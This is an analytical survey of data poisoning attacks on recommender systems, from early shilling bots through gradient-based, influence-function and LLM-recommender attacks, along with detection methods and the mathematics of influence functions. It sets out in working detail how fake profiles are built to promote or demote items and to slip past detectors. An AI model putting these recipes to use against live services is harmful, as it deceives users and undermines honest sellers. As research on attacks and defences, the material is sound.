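Early work on these attacks called them "shilling", after the accomplice who praises a seller's goods while posing as a customer. The attacks usually targeted nearest-neighbour recommenders, which predict a user's rating of an item from ratings by similar users or of similar items. In *Collaborative recommendation*, O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004) showed that fake users could raise or lower these predictions for chosen items. In *Recommender Systems*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) found that such attacks can succeed even when the attacker knows little about the items and their ratings.

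*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) compared two ways of generating fake ratings, using nearly a million MovieLens ratings (1 to 5 stars) from 7,463 users. "RandomBot" gives the target film the highest or lowest possible rating and every other film a random rating around 3.6 stars, the overall average. "AverageBot" instead centres each random rating on that film's average, which many sites publish. The table shows how many stars the bots added to the predicted ratings of 22 target films.

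| Recommender | Bot | 25 bots | 50 bots | 100 bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares users | RandomBot | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| | AverageBot | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Compares items | RandomBot | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | AverageBot | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

One AverageBot for every 300 real users was enough to add a full star when the recommender compared users. The average prediction error rose by no more than 0.023 stars in any of the 24 experiments, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack. The bots were conspicuous, however, because each rated all 3,404 films.

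### The budget and the goals

These recipes do not use knowledge of how the recommender learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, instead optimise the fake ratings against a known learner. They defend this white-box assumption as the worst case and add that an insider could reveal the algorithm and its settings.

Under the poisoning budget, the attacker can add fake users up to a fraction α of the number of real users, each fake user can rate at most B items, and every rating must lie between −Λ and Λ. Recent attacks still use a similar budget. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) also limits the share of fake users and the number of items each may rate, but it uses a surrogate model instead of the known learner.

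Let r̄ᵢⱼ be the prediction for honest user i and item j before the attack, and r̂ᵢⱼ the prediction afterwards. Li and colleagues define three objectives for the attacker to maximise:

- The availability objective is the sum of (r̂ᵢⱼ − r̄ᵢⱼ)² over all the ratings that honest users have not given. It rewards any change in the predictions.
- The integrity objective is the sum of w(j)r̂ᵢⱼ over all honest users and a chosen set of items. A positive weight w(j) promotes an item and a negative one demotes it.
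- The hybrid objective is μ₁ times the availability objective plus μ₂ times the integrity objective.

A negative μ₁ gives what Li and colleagues call a "light trace". The attacker promotes a film but is penalised for disturbing other predictions, which makes the attack harder to notice. All three objectives concern predicted ratings, whereas *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) describes an attack on ranked lists of recommendations.

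### One fake rating

A recommender with a single factor shows how a fake rating works. Suppose that four honest users, each with a factor of 1, rate a film 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and that λ = 1. The formula for the film's factor becomes

v = Σᵢ rᵢuᵢ/(λ + Σᵢ uᵢ²) = 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8

The attacker adds one fake user, also with a factor of 1, who rates the film +2. The film's factor rises to (4 + 2)/(1 + 5) = 1.0. If the fake user rates it −2 instead, the factor falls to (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The predicted rating for a real user with a factor of 1 who has not rated the film is now 1.0 or 0.33, instead of 0.8.

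A fake rating of r moves the film's factor by (r − 0.8)/6, so the attacker can lower it by up to 0.47 but raise it by only 0.2. The availability objective has a local maximum at each end of the rating scale. A search that starts from a fake rating above 0.8 therefore climbs to +2 and stops there, even though −2 would cause more than five times the squared change. With 40 honest raters instead of four, the same +2 moves the factor only from 0.976 to 1.0, about one eighth as far.

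So far the fake user has had the same tastes as the honest ones. Its factor depends on the other films it rates, and the table shows what happens when those ratings give it a different factor.

| Fake user's factor | Fake rating | Film's new factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | +2 | 0.80 |
| −1 | +2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +2 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.00 |

A high rating from a user with opposite tastes lowers the film's predicted rating for everyone else. A fake user with a factor of 2 is better at demoting the film than at promoting it, because the clean model already predicts that such a user will rate it 1.6, which is close to a rating of 2. The fake user's ratings of other films, which the shilling literature calls filler, can therefore determine whether the attack works.

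With more than one factor, the effect of a fake rating also depends on who gave the honest ratings. Suppose the four honest raters have the vector (0, 1) and the fake user has (1, 0). The fake rating of +2 then moves the first coordinate of the film's vector from 0 to 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The honest ratings do not reduce this shift, because they contain no information about how much people with the vector (1, 0) would like the film.

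Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, found the same pattern in experiments. They generated users from MovieLens and from Goodreads, a site for rating books, sorted them into four groups by taste, and had 100 fake users imitate one group. With user vectors fixed and item vectors retrained, real ratings from that group made the target item harder to promote. When all the target item's real ratings came from the other three groups, the attack still raised its predicted rating more than 95 percent of the way to the maximum, so an item's total number of ratings is a poor guide to how well it is protected.

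### The gradient and what it holds fixed

Choosing which items each fake user should rate is a hard combinatorial problem, so Li and colleagues pick B items at random for each user and optimise only the ratings. They use projected gradient ascent, which starts from random ratings and, like Mei and Zhu's method, alternates retraining with small gradient steps. After each step, it sets any rating above Λ to Λ and any below −Λ to −Λ.

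For alternating minimisation, the gradient comes from the stationarity equations, which set the derivative of the training objective to zero. For item j, the equation is

λvⱼ = Σᵢ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)uᵢ

where i runs over the honest and fake users who rated the item. (Li and colleagues print the penalties in the training objective with 2λ, which would put 2λ on the left here. Their own equation has λ.) Collecting the terms in vⱼ gives

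Aⱼvⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼuᵢ, with Aⱼ = λI + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Now let fake user a change its rating of item j slightly. If all the user vectors stay fixed, only one term on the right changes, and so

∂vⱼ/∂rₐⱼ = Aⱼ⁻¹uₐ

The printed version has an honest user's vector in place of uₐ. In the one-factor example, the formula gives 1/6, which matches the shifts calculated there. The same argument with the item vectors fixed gives the change in the fake user's vector. Li and colleagues set the derivative to zero for the honest users' vectors, reasoning that the honest ratings do not change.

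But the honest users' vectors do respond, because the learner fits them to item vectors that have changed. An exact implicit gradient would account for this with the Hessian of all the vectors together. Li and colleagues in effect keep only the small blocks on its diagonal, one for each user or item, and ignore the links between them. This takes far less computation. With 138,000 users, 27,000 films and ten factors, the full Hessian has about 2.7 trillion entries, while each block is a 10 × 10 matrix. The blocks are also always invertible when λ is positive. The full Hessian is not invertible when there are several factors, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the training objective unchanged.

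The missing response, the change in honest users' factors, can be small. In the one-factor example, suppose the squared factors of an honest user's other films add up to 8. When the target film's factor rises from 0.8 to 1.0, refitting the user's factor lowers it from 1 to 0.984. If the sum is only 1, the user's factor falls to 0.947. Shams and Leith expect modest changes in honest users' vectors when training runs to convergence, since the target is only one of the many items each user has rated. Their reasoning covers attacks on a single item, whereas an availability attack moves many item vectors at once.

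The approximation has a more serious effect on filler ratings. By the chain rule, the slope of the attacker's objective R is

∂R/∂rₐⱼ = Σᵢ (∂R/∂r̂ᵢⱼ) uᵢᵀAⱼ⁻¹uₐ

where i runs over the honest users. For the integrity objective, ∂R/∂r̂ᵢⱼ is w(j) for the chosen items and zero for all others. The attacker therefore gets no guidance on the filler ratings, which stay at their random starting values, even though they determine uₐ and can reverse the effect of the attack. A fake user whose random list of B items does not include a chosen item has no slope to follow at all. Later work criticised this shortcut.

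### Handling the kink in the nuclear norm

The nuclear norm has a kink wherever a singular value is zero, just as |x| has one at x = 0. The usual substitute for a derivative at such a point is the subdifferential, the set of all slopes that fit under the kink. For |x| at zero, this is every number from −1 to 1. For the nuclear norm at X = USVᵀ, where S is the diagonal matrix of nonzero singular values and U and V hold the matching user and item vectors, it consists of all matrices

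UVᵀ + W, with UᵀW = 0, WV = 0 and no singular value of W above 1

At the optimum, the errors on the known ratings must equal λ times some member of this set. In terms of the rows uᵢ of U and vⱼ of V, every known rating then satisfies

rᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ(S + λI)vⱼ + λwᵢⱼ

Li and colleagues hold W and the rank fixed and differentiate these equations. For one fake user, they form a linear system in uₐ, with an equation for each item the user rated. If there are fewer ratings than factors, the system has many solutions, and if there are more, it may have none. A small ridge penalty τ gives a unique approximate answer in both cases:

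∂uₐ/∂rₐⱼ ≈ (PᵀP + τI)⁻¹(S + λI)vⱼ

The rows of P are vₗᵀ(S + λI) for the items l that the fake user rated. The derivative of an item vector has the same form, and the honest users' vectors again stay fixed.

The predictions also depend on the singular values, and the printed derivative of these with respect to a rating looks wrong. Li and colleagues treat everything else in one equation as constant and obtain 1/(uₐₖvⱼₖ) for the k-th singular value. For a matrix with no missing ratings and distinct singular values, the exact derivative is uₐₖvⱼₖ. A single column with entries 3 and 4 has the singular value 5, and increasing the 3 raises it at a rate of 0.6, but the printed formula gives 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The sign is correct, but the formula gives the largest values where a rating has the least effect. This can misdirect the search, as in Mei and Zhu's attack on SVMs.

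### Fake users who resemble real ones

Real users rate popular films far more often than obscure ones. Fake users who pick their films at random therefore stand out, and Li and colleagues propose a second method to make them less conspicuous. It starts from a prior distribution meant to describe normal behaviour, in which each rating of item j is normally distributed with mean ξⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, both estimated from real users. The attacker then draws the fake ratings at random, with probability density proportional to

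exp(−Σ (rₐⱼ − ξⱼ)²/(2σⱼ²) + βR)

The constant β controls how much the attack favours damage over disguise. At β = 0 the fake ratings follow the prior exactly, and a larger β favours ratings that raise the attacker's objective R. If R increases linearly with one fake rating, with slope g, that rating is normally distributed with mean ξ + βσ²g. For example, with ξ = 0.5, σ = 1, β = 0.6 and g = 1, the fake ratings average 1.1, while plain gradient ascent would push them all to 2.

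In the real problem, g depends on all the fake ratings together, so the attacker cannot sample from this distribution directly. Li and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which moves the ratings along the gradient of the log density and adds random noise at each step. The noise spreads the samples over the distribution so they don't all settle at its peak.

SGLD gives every fake user a rating for every film, so the attacker keeps only each fake user's B ratings furthest from zero and clips them to the allowed range. This also makes the choice of films more realistic, because rarely rated films are seldom selected. The printed formulas for ξⱼ and σⱼ divide by the number of all users, which in effect counts a missing rating as zero, so these films have a mean and a spread close to zero. But the selection also removes lukewarm ratings, which real users do give.

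### The MovieLens experiments

Li and colleagues tested alternating minimisation on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users. They shifted the ratings to a scale from −2 to 2 and considered only users who had rated at least 20 films. For the integrity attacks, they picked one film at random from those with an average predicted rating of about 0.8.

They measured the average predicted rating of that film and the root mean square error (RMSE) of predicted ratings for films each user had not rated. This RMSE compares the predictions after the attack with the clean model's predictions rather than with users' true opinions, so it measures how much the attack changed the predictions, not exactly how much less accurate they became.

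Projected gradient ascent changed the predictions most, SGLD changed them slightly less, and fake users with random ratings of random films changed them least. Both optimised methods also promoted the chosen film more than random ratings did. An attacker who tried to lower the film's rating as well as raise the RMSE achieved a slightly lower RMSE than one who tried only to raise it. An attacker who tried only to lower the film's rating reduced its average predicted rating from 0.8 to about −0.3. With the light-trace penalty, the rating fell only to about −0.1.

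Nuclear norm minimisation needs more computation, so Li and colleagues tested it on a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films. The results were broadly similar, though the test is too small to show how well the attack would work on the full data.

The random baseline was weak because its fake users, unlike Lam and Riedl's bots 12 years earlier, did not deliberately give the target film an extreme rating. The experiments therefore show that optimisation beats random ratings, but not that it beats a good hand-made profile. Shams and Leith describe a later attack on deep-learning recommenders that was only marginally more effective than the simple average attack.

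Li and colleagues tested whether the fake users resembled real ones by using a paired t-test to compare the items each group had rated. The difference was significant for projected gradient ascent (p < 0.05) but not for SGLD with β = 0.6 (p about 0.7). They chose this β because the p-value levelled off there while the attack did only slightly less damage, and larger values of β made the fake users easier to detect.

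A p-value of 0.7 does not rule out a difference between real and fake users, because a paired t-test only checks whether the average difference is zero. For example, if the pairs are films, half of real users and a tenth of fake users might rate film A, with the shares reversed for film B. The differences are then 0.4 and −0.4, which average to zero, so the test does not detect them.

Comparing which items people rate also ignores the ratings themselves and the correlations between them. The SGLD prior treats each rating as independent of the others, so a fake user may love two films even though hardly any real person likes both. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that defenders look for such unusual correlations. Defenders can also examine items. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, look for items whose vectors move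 suddenly when a new block of ratings arrives, and report that this works even when the attacker tries to disguise the fake profiles. In their simulations of honest ratings, an item's vector settled after about 100 ratings, so a large jump after that is suspicious even if each new user looks ordinary.

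## Do the attacks work on recommenders that rank items and hide their data?

Li and colleagues judged their attack by how far it moved predicted ratings, but most services show each user only a short list of the N unseen items with the highest predictions. An item that just misses the list gains nothing from a higher predicted rating.

Suppose a recommender predicts that Ann and Ben would each rate a film 0.8. The last film on Ann's recommendation list has a predicted rating of 0.9, and the last on Ben's has 1.8. An attack that adds 0.05 to Ann's prediction and 0.9 to Ben's raises the average by 0.475 but puts the film on neither list. Adding 0.2 to Ann's alone raises the average by only 0.1 but puts the film on her list.

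Later work therefore measures an attack by its hit ratio, the share of real users whose top-N list contains the target item. HR@10 is the hit ratio for lists of ten. The hit ratio, like the number of classification errors, has no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute.

### An objective for top-N lists

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, compare the target item t with every item i on a user's current list. Their attacker minimises

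Σᵤ Σᵢ g(r̂ᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤₜ) + η Σⱼ |wⱼ|, with g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x/b))

where wⱼ is the fake user's rating of item j and the penalty η keeps most of these ratings small. With b = 0.01, the value they used, g is close to 1 for each item ranked above the target and close to 0 for each item below it. Its slope is 25 at a tie but more than 5,000 times smaller once the target trails by a tenth of a rating point. The attacker therefore concentrates on users like Ann. An item that trails far behind on every list gives almost no slope to follow.

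The attack builds one fake user at a time. It lets the ratings take any value between zero and the maximum, minimises the loss, and keeps the n items with the largest ratings as filler. It then discards the optimised ratings, gives the target the maximum rating, and gives each filler item a random rating drawn around its real average, much as in Lam and Riedl's AverageBot. The optimisation therefore determines only which items to rate, the reverse of Li and colleagues' gradient ascent.

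The gradient still relies on Li and colleagues' shortcut of holding the honest users' vectors fixed. As printed, it also ignores how the filler ratings change the fake user's own vector. The gradient for an item on none of the lists in the loss therefore comes only from the penalty.

Fang and colleagues also restrict the loss to 400 "influential" users. An influence function estimates how far deleting one rating would move the target's predicted rating for each user. They add up the absolute changes over all users, then over all the ratings a person gave, and call the total that person's influence. They call choosing the best 400 people NP-hard and prove that a greedy method achieves at least 63 percent of the optimum. But they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so the 400 highest scorers are exactly the best group. The sum is only an approximation, since deleting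 many people together can have a different effect. People who strongly affect the target's predictions also may not have recommendation lists that are easy for the target to enter.

They tested the attack on Amazon's digital music ratings, with 8,844 users, and on reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses, with 11,534. Each fake user rated 20 filler items. Without an attack, a random target item appeared in the top ten for 0.17 percent of users on Music and 0.15 percent on Yelp. The table gives the hit ratio in percent, averaged over ten target items, when the attacker knows everything. The first two attacks come from Li and colleagues, and the other three use the new loss.

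| Data, share of fake users | Gradient ascent | SGLD | All users | 400 random users | 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, 0.3% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Music, 0.5% | 9.5 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Music, 1% | 18.0 | 19.9 | 24.9 | 20.5 | 25.7 |
| Music, 3% | 36.8 | 35.9 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| Music, 5% | 57.0 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 60.2 |
| Yelp, 0.3% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
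| Yelp, 0.5% | 16.2 | 17.6 | 23.0 | 16.5 | 22.6 |
| Yelp, 1% | 41.6 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 |
| Yelp, 3% | 49.2 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 49.2 | 54.3 |
| Yelp, 5% | 64.4 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The ranking loss helps most when there are few fake users. With 5 percent fake users, even the older attacks put the item on more than half of all lists. Influence functions add little to the damage, since using the 400 influential users works barely better than using all users, and in one case works worse. But they let the attacker ignore more than 95 percent of users, whereas choosing 400 users at random loses most of the advantage.

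In a second experiment, the attacker saw only some of the ratings and did not know how many factors the recommender used. The attack grew stronger as the attacker saw more ratings, and it beat SGLD throughout. A wrong guess at the number of factors made little difference. The attacker still knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation. The visible ratings were also those closest to the target item in the network of users and items, and these might be more useful than a random sample of the same size.

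### Following the gradient through training

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, criticised four earlier attacks, including those of Li and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, for using only part of the gradient. A fake rating can enter the formula for a prediction directly, and it also changes the parameters learned in training. The four attacks accounted only for the direct effect.

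Their remedy is to differentiate the training run itself. If the surrogate trains by gradient descent with step size α, and J is the derivative of its parameters with respect to the fake data, then each training step updates J by

J ← (I − αH)J − α ∂G/∂D

where H is the Hessian, G the gradient of the training loss and D the data, as in Mei and Zhu's attack. If J settles down, it satisfies HJ = −∂G/∂D, which is Mei and Zhu's equation for the implicit gradient. Unrolling the training run in this way never requires the inverse of H, which does not exist for matrix factorisation with several factors. But the attacker has to store the parameters from every step, so Tang and colleagues also tried unrolling only the last few.

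On artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, unrolling all 100 training steps gave the target an HR@10 of 0.568, while unrolling about 5 percent of them gave 0.368. But when the surrogate was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each item's list of clicks, a partly unrolled gradient worked better than the full one. Tang and colleagues suggest that a little noise in the gradient helps the search escape poor local optima.

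They then tested whether fake users built against one recommender also work on others. The data were check-ins at 14,000 venues by 13,100 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing network. The attacker knew the data but not the victim model, and added 131 fake users, 1 percent of the real total. To build them, the attacker used a matrix factorisation model as a surrogate and unrolled the last 10 percent of its training steps. The table shows the percentage of users who had at least one of five target venues in their top 50 recommendations, before and after the attack.

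| Victim model | Top 5% of venues by popularity | 75th–95th percentile | 50th–75th percentile | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 10.1 → 14.1 | 3.5 → 5.9 | 0.7 → 2.9 | 0.1 → 1.8 |
| Item autoencoder | 10.4 → 12.7 | 3.7 → 4.6 | 0.6 → 2.1 | 0.1 → 1.4 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8 → 12.5 | 2.9 → 5.8 | 1.1 → 2.6 | 0.2 → 1.8 |
| Variational autoencoder | 9.6 → 16.8 | 2.3 → 3.7 | 0.9 → 1.2 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
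| Metric learning | 11.6 → 16.0 | 2.5 → 4.8 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
| Item neighbours | 15.0 → 25.5 | 2.2 → 8.1 | 1.7 → 2.3 | 0.7 → 1.9 |

The attack raised the hit ratio in all 24 cases, including on models that compare users and items by distance or with a neural network instead of a dot product. Tang and colleagues conclude that obscure items are harder to promote. Obscure items did generally gain fewer percentage points, but for matrix factorisation the obscure venues' hit ratio rose from 0.05 to 1.83 percent, a far larger relative gain than that of the popular venues.

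Fake users built with the older shortcut transferred much less well in most cases. But with the autoencoder as surrogate, unrolling usually gave no better transfer than the direct part alone, so the choice of surrogate matters as well as the gradient's accuracy. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, had also found transfer in the opposite direction, from a nearest-neighbour recommender to matrix factorisation and neural models. Their attack did poorly against neighbour methods that measured similarity by Euclidean distance.

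### Aiming at one group of users

An attacker may care about only some users, such as the likely buyers of a product. Shams and Leith targeted groups of users in their experiments without using a gradient. Their fake users gave the target item the top rating and copied the target group's average ratings of filler items. These fillers were items that the group liked consistently and more than other groups did. At least 90 percent of the fake users ended up in the intended group.

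Shams and Leith separated the effects on user and item vectors by holding one set fixed and retraining the other. With the item vectors fixed, no honest user's vector changes, because it depends only on that user's own ratings and the item vectors. If the recommender makes predictions for a whole group from the average of its members' vectors, fake members can still shift that average, but they shift it less when the group is large.

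With the user vectors fixed, the attack acts through the target item's vector. Their update formula simplifies if m fake users all have the target group's vector u. The item's predicted rating for that group then moves towards the maximum by the fraction

mq/(1 + mq), with q = uᵀA⁻¹u and A = λI + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where i runs over the item's honest raters. If N honest raters also have the vector u, the fraction is roughly m/(N + m), so 100 fake users against 250 honest raters move the prediction about 29 percent of the way. If the honest raters' vectors are at right angles to u, their number drops out of the formula, which explains why ratings from other groups protected an item so little. Adding more users to the target group does not help either, unless they rate the item.

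All groups share one vector for each item, so an attack on one group also affects the others. Suppose one group has the vector (1, −1) and another has (−1, 1). Moving an item's vector from (0, 1) to (1, 0) raises its predicted rating from −1 to 1 for the first group and lowers it from 1 to −1 for the second. The groups in the MovieLens and Goodreads data were less opposed than this. In both datasets, six of the ten factors had the same sign in all four groups, and promoting an item to one group usually promoted it to the rest.

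The pattern persisted when Shams and Leith replaced the dot product with a neural network, and when they used neural networks to produce the vectors. They measured predicted ratings rather than hit ratios, so the experiments do not show how many recommendation lists included the item. They suggest retraining item vectors less often than user vectors as one defence, though this would also delay the effect of honest ratings.

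### Fewer accounts and less information

The experiments so far mostly assume that the attacker can see the ratings. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on recommenders that train across users' own devices, says that access to all or most interaction data is often unrealistic. Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that some data, such as Amazon reviews, is public. Getting enough accounts is another obstacle, since a 1 percent attack on a site with a million users needs 10,000 of them.

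Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to make the attack work with fake users as 0.1 percent or less of all users. Their attacker trains a surrogate model on half the data and looks for a "trigger" item that is easy to promote to the chosen users. The fake users then select the trigger and the target together, so the recommender learns to associate them. The attacker optimises the fake profiles to promote both items.

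On Amazon book data, IndirectAD used ten fake accounts to raise the target's HR@20 from zero to 1.14 percent in a group of similar users, while Tang and colleagues' attack left it at zero. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.0952, which implies a group of about 1,050 people, so 1.14 percent is 12 of them. That is a large effect for ten accounts but small in absolute terms. On MovieLens, most of the gains were under half a percentage point, about as large as the differences between runs of the clean models. IndirectAD's advantage over Tang and colleagues' attack also varies with the set-up. In a later test on the book data, IndirectAD reached 0.74 percent and Tang and colleagues' attack 0.31 percent.

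Newer recommenders built on language models treat a user's history as a sequence and generate the next item's code piece by piece. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked such a system without access to its model, training data or gradients. Their attacker can add up to about 1 percent fake histories, see the catalogue and query the recommender for its top suggestions.

Fake histories of random items followed by the target hardly worked. Among users who had just chosen a particular popular item, they raised the target's HR@10 by 0.1 percentage points on Amazon industrial products, 0.0 on office products and 1.3 on short videos. When the attacker inserted that popular item just before the target in every fake history, the gains for the same users were 43.3, 33.5 and 9.8 points. These figures don't measure the effect on other users. Zhang and colleagues then used the recommender's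 output to choose the earlier items as well, favouring common items after which the recommender already tended to suggest the popular one. This improved on competing attacks by up to 16.3 points.

Other attackers also change the item's description. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) adds fake histories and uses a language model to rewrite the item's title to resemble the titles of frequently recommended items.

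Two early findings also hold for these systems. Whether a fake profile works still depends largely on the items it contains besides the target, as it did on the filler ratings in matrix factorisation. A targeted attack can still leave the rest of the service almost unchanged, as Lam and Riedl's bots did. Zhang and colleagues report that recommendations stayed accurate for users outside the attack. The gradient formulas are less applicable, because an attacker limited to querying the system can differentiate only a surrogate model.

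Neither Mao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues attacked a live service, but Mao and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did. A 2013 attack on YouTube, Google and Amazon used forged web requests to alter real users' histories, which Chen and colleagues say is possible only on a small scale. A 2017 attack on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp faked visits to pairs of items. Mao and colleagues caution that their results do not show that their attack would get past a real platform's checks on new accounts, bots and fraud.

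### Detecting the fake users

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that hand-made profiles follow fixed patterns, so defenders can detect them once they know those patterns. Optimised profiles are harder to spot, but the error rates depend heavily on what the attacker and the defender each know.

Fang and colleagues gave the defender an advantage. For each attack, they trained an SVM detector on six statistics of each user's ratings, using 800 fake users from that same attack and 800 real users. By comparison, the Yelp attack contained only 58 fake users at a share of 0.5 percent. The detector still missed a large fraction of the fake users and removed some real users.

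Removing the suspected fake users still weakened small attacks considerably. On Yelp, with an attack size of 0.5 percent, it cut the hit ratio of the influence-based attack from 22.6 to 4.7 percent, and that of Li and colleagues' gradient ascent from 16.2 to 0.6 percent. At 3 percent, the influence-based attack still reached 39.7 percent, down from 54.3. To disguise its fake users, this attack needs the average and spread of each filler item's real ratings. An attacker who has to guess these would probably be easier to catch, but a defender who has never seen the attack would probably miss more fake users.

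The defender can also examine users' vectors in a different model. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the optimised fake users chose popular and obscure venues in nearly the same proportions as real users. Their vectors did not cluster together in the matrix factorisation model that the attacker had used as a surrogate, but they looked suspicious in a variational autoencoder. Once a defender has identified a few fake users, other users with similar vectors in such a model are also suspect.

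Mao and colleagues report detection as an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake user a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. An existing detector, "Catch the Black Sheep", scored at most 0.22 against IndirectAD. They call this extremely low, but it means that the detector usually rates fake users as less suspicious than real ones. A defender who noticed this and reversed the ranking would get at least 0.78.

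A second detector scored each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together in the data. With 0.1 percent fake users, it reached an AUC of 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the trigger and the target. When only 30 percent of them did, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74 to 0.40 percent. Even the higher AUC is of limited use when fake users are so rare. A detector with an AUC of 0.72 might catch a third of them while flagging a tenth of honest users. Among the roughly 22,000 people in the book data, it would catch three of the ten fake accounts and wrongly flag about 2,200 real customers.

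## What does an influence function say about a training point, and how accurate is it?

An influence function estimates the result of retraining a model without a given training point, using only the finished model and its training data. Fang and colleagues used one to find the users who mattered most to a target item, because retraining the recommender without each rating in turn would have taken too long.

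Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how far one observation can move an estimate. Louis Jaeckel described a version in 1972 called the "infinitesimal jackknife". In a 1974 paper on robust estimation, Frank Hampel asked how fast an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a point x. For the mean, the rate is x minus the mean, so one extreme value can distort it without limit, whereas the rate for the median is bounded and one extreme value hardly affects it. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg used the same rate of change to find observations that dominate a regression. In 2004, Andreas Christmann and Ingo Steinwart used it to study the robustness of kernel methods, which include SVMs.

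Most of the early experiments were small. Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper, for example, used 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made the calculation practical for models with thousands of parameters.

### The derivative with respect to a point's weight

Suppose the learner minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ), where each zᵢ is a training example with its label and L includes any regulariser. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new optimum satisfies

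∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε changes, θ has to change so that this stays true. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where θ̂ is the trained model and H is the Hessian of the average loss. Therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The influence function is Mei and Zhu's implicit gradient, taken with respect to a training point's weight instead of its features. Each training point starts with weight 1/n, so removing z means changing its weight by ε = −1/n, which should change the model's parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

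A training example's weight can vary continuously even when its label or words cannot. One can therefore estimate the effect of flipping a label by subtracting the influence of the original example from that of its relabelled copy. Mei and Zhu did not address such discrete changes. Koh and Liang point out that influence functions cover them, but did not test this on attacks.

The chain rule turns the change in the model into a change in the loss on a test point:

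I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If I is positive, giving z more weight raises the test loss, so z harms that prediction. Removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n.

Logistic regression shows what each factor does. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the training point's label, and p_t the probability it gives to the test point's label. Leaving out the bias and the regulariser's own gradient, the formula becomes

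I = −y_t y (1 − p_t)(1 − p) x_tᵀH⁻¹x

The factor 1 − p measures how strongly the training point pulls on the model, so a few outliers with a high loss can dominate. The factor 1 − p_t is small when the model classifies the test point with confidence, since a confident prediction is hard to change. The last factor compares the two inputs and gives extra weight to directions in which the training data vary little, because few other points constrain the model there.

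Koh and Liang checked that the formula needs these factors, using a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s and a test image of a 7. Without 1 − p, the formula exaggerated the influence of many training images. Without H⁻¹, it wrongly made every 7 appear helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Many of the harmful images were 7s that, by the model's measure, were very different from the test image.

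### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. Koh and Liang's classifier of all ten MNIST digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion. Forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training points.

Koh and Liang compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test) once for each test point, without forming the Hessian H or its inverse. The influence of each training point z is then −s·∇L(z). To find s, they only need to multiply H by vectors. For one training example, each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient, or roughly p operations.

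One way to find s is conjugate gradients, a standard method for minimising a quadratic function. With v = ∇L(z_test), the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt is H⁻¹v. The method reaches it in at most p steps and usually comes close in far fewer, but each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

The other way is stochastic estimation, which Koh and Liang took from work by Agarwal and co-authors. It starts with s = v and repeats

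s ← v + (I − Hᵢ)s

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. Averaged over the random draws, this adds up the series H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, which converges if the loss is scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

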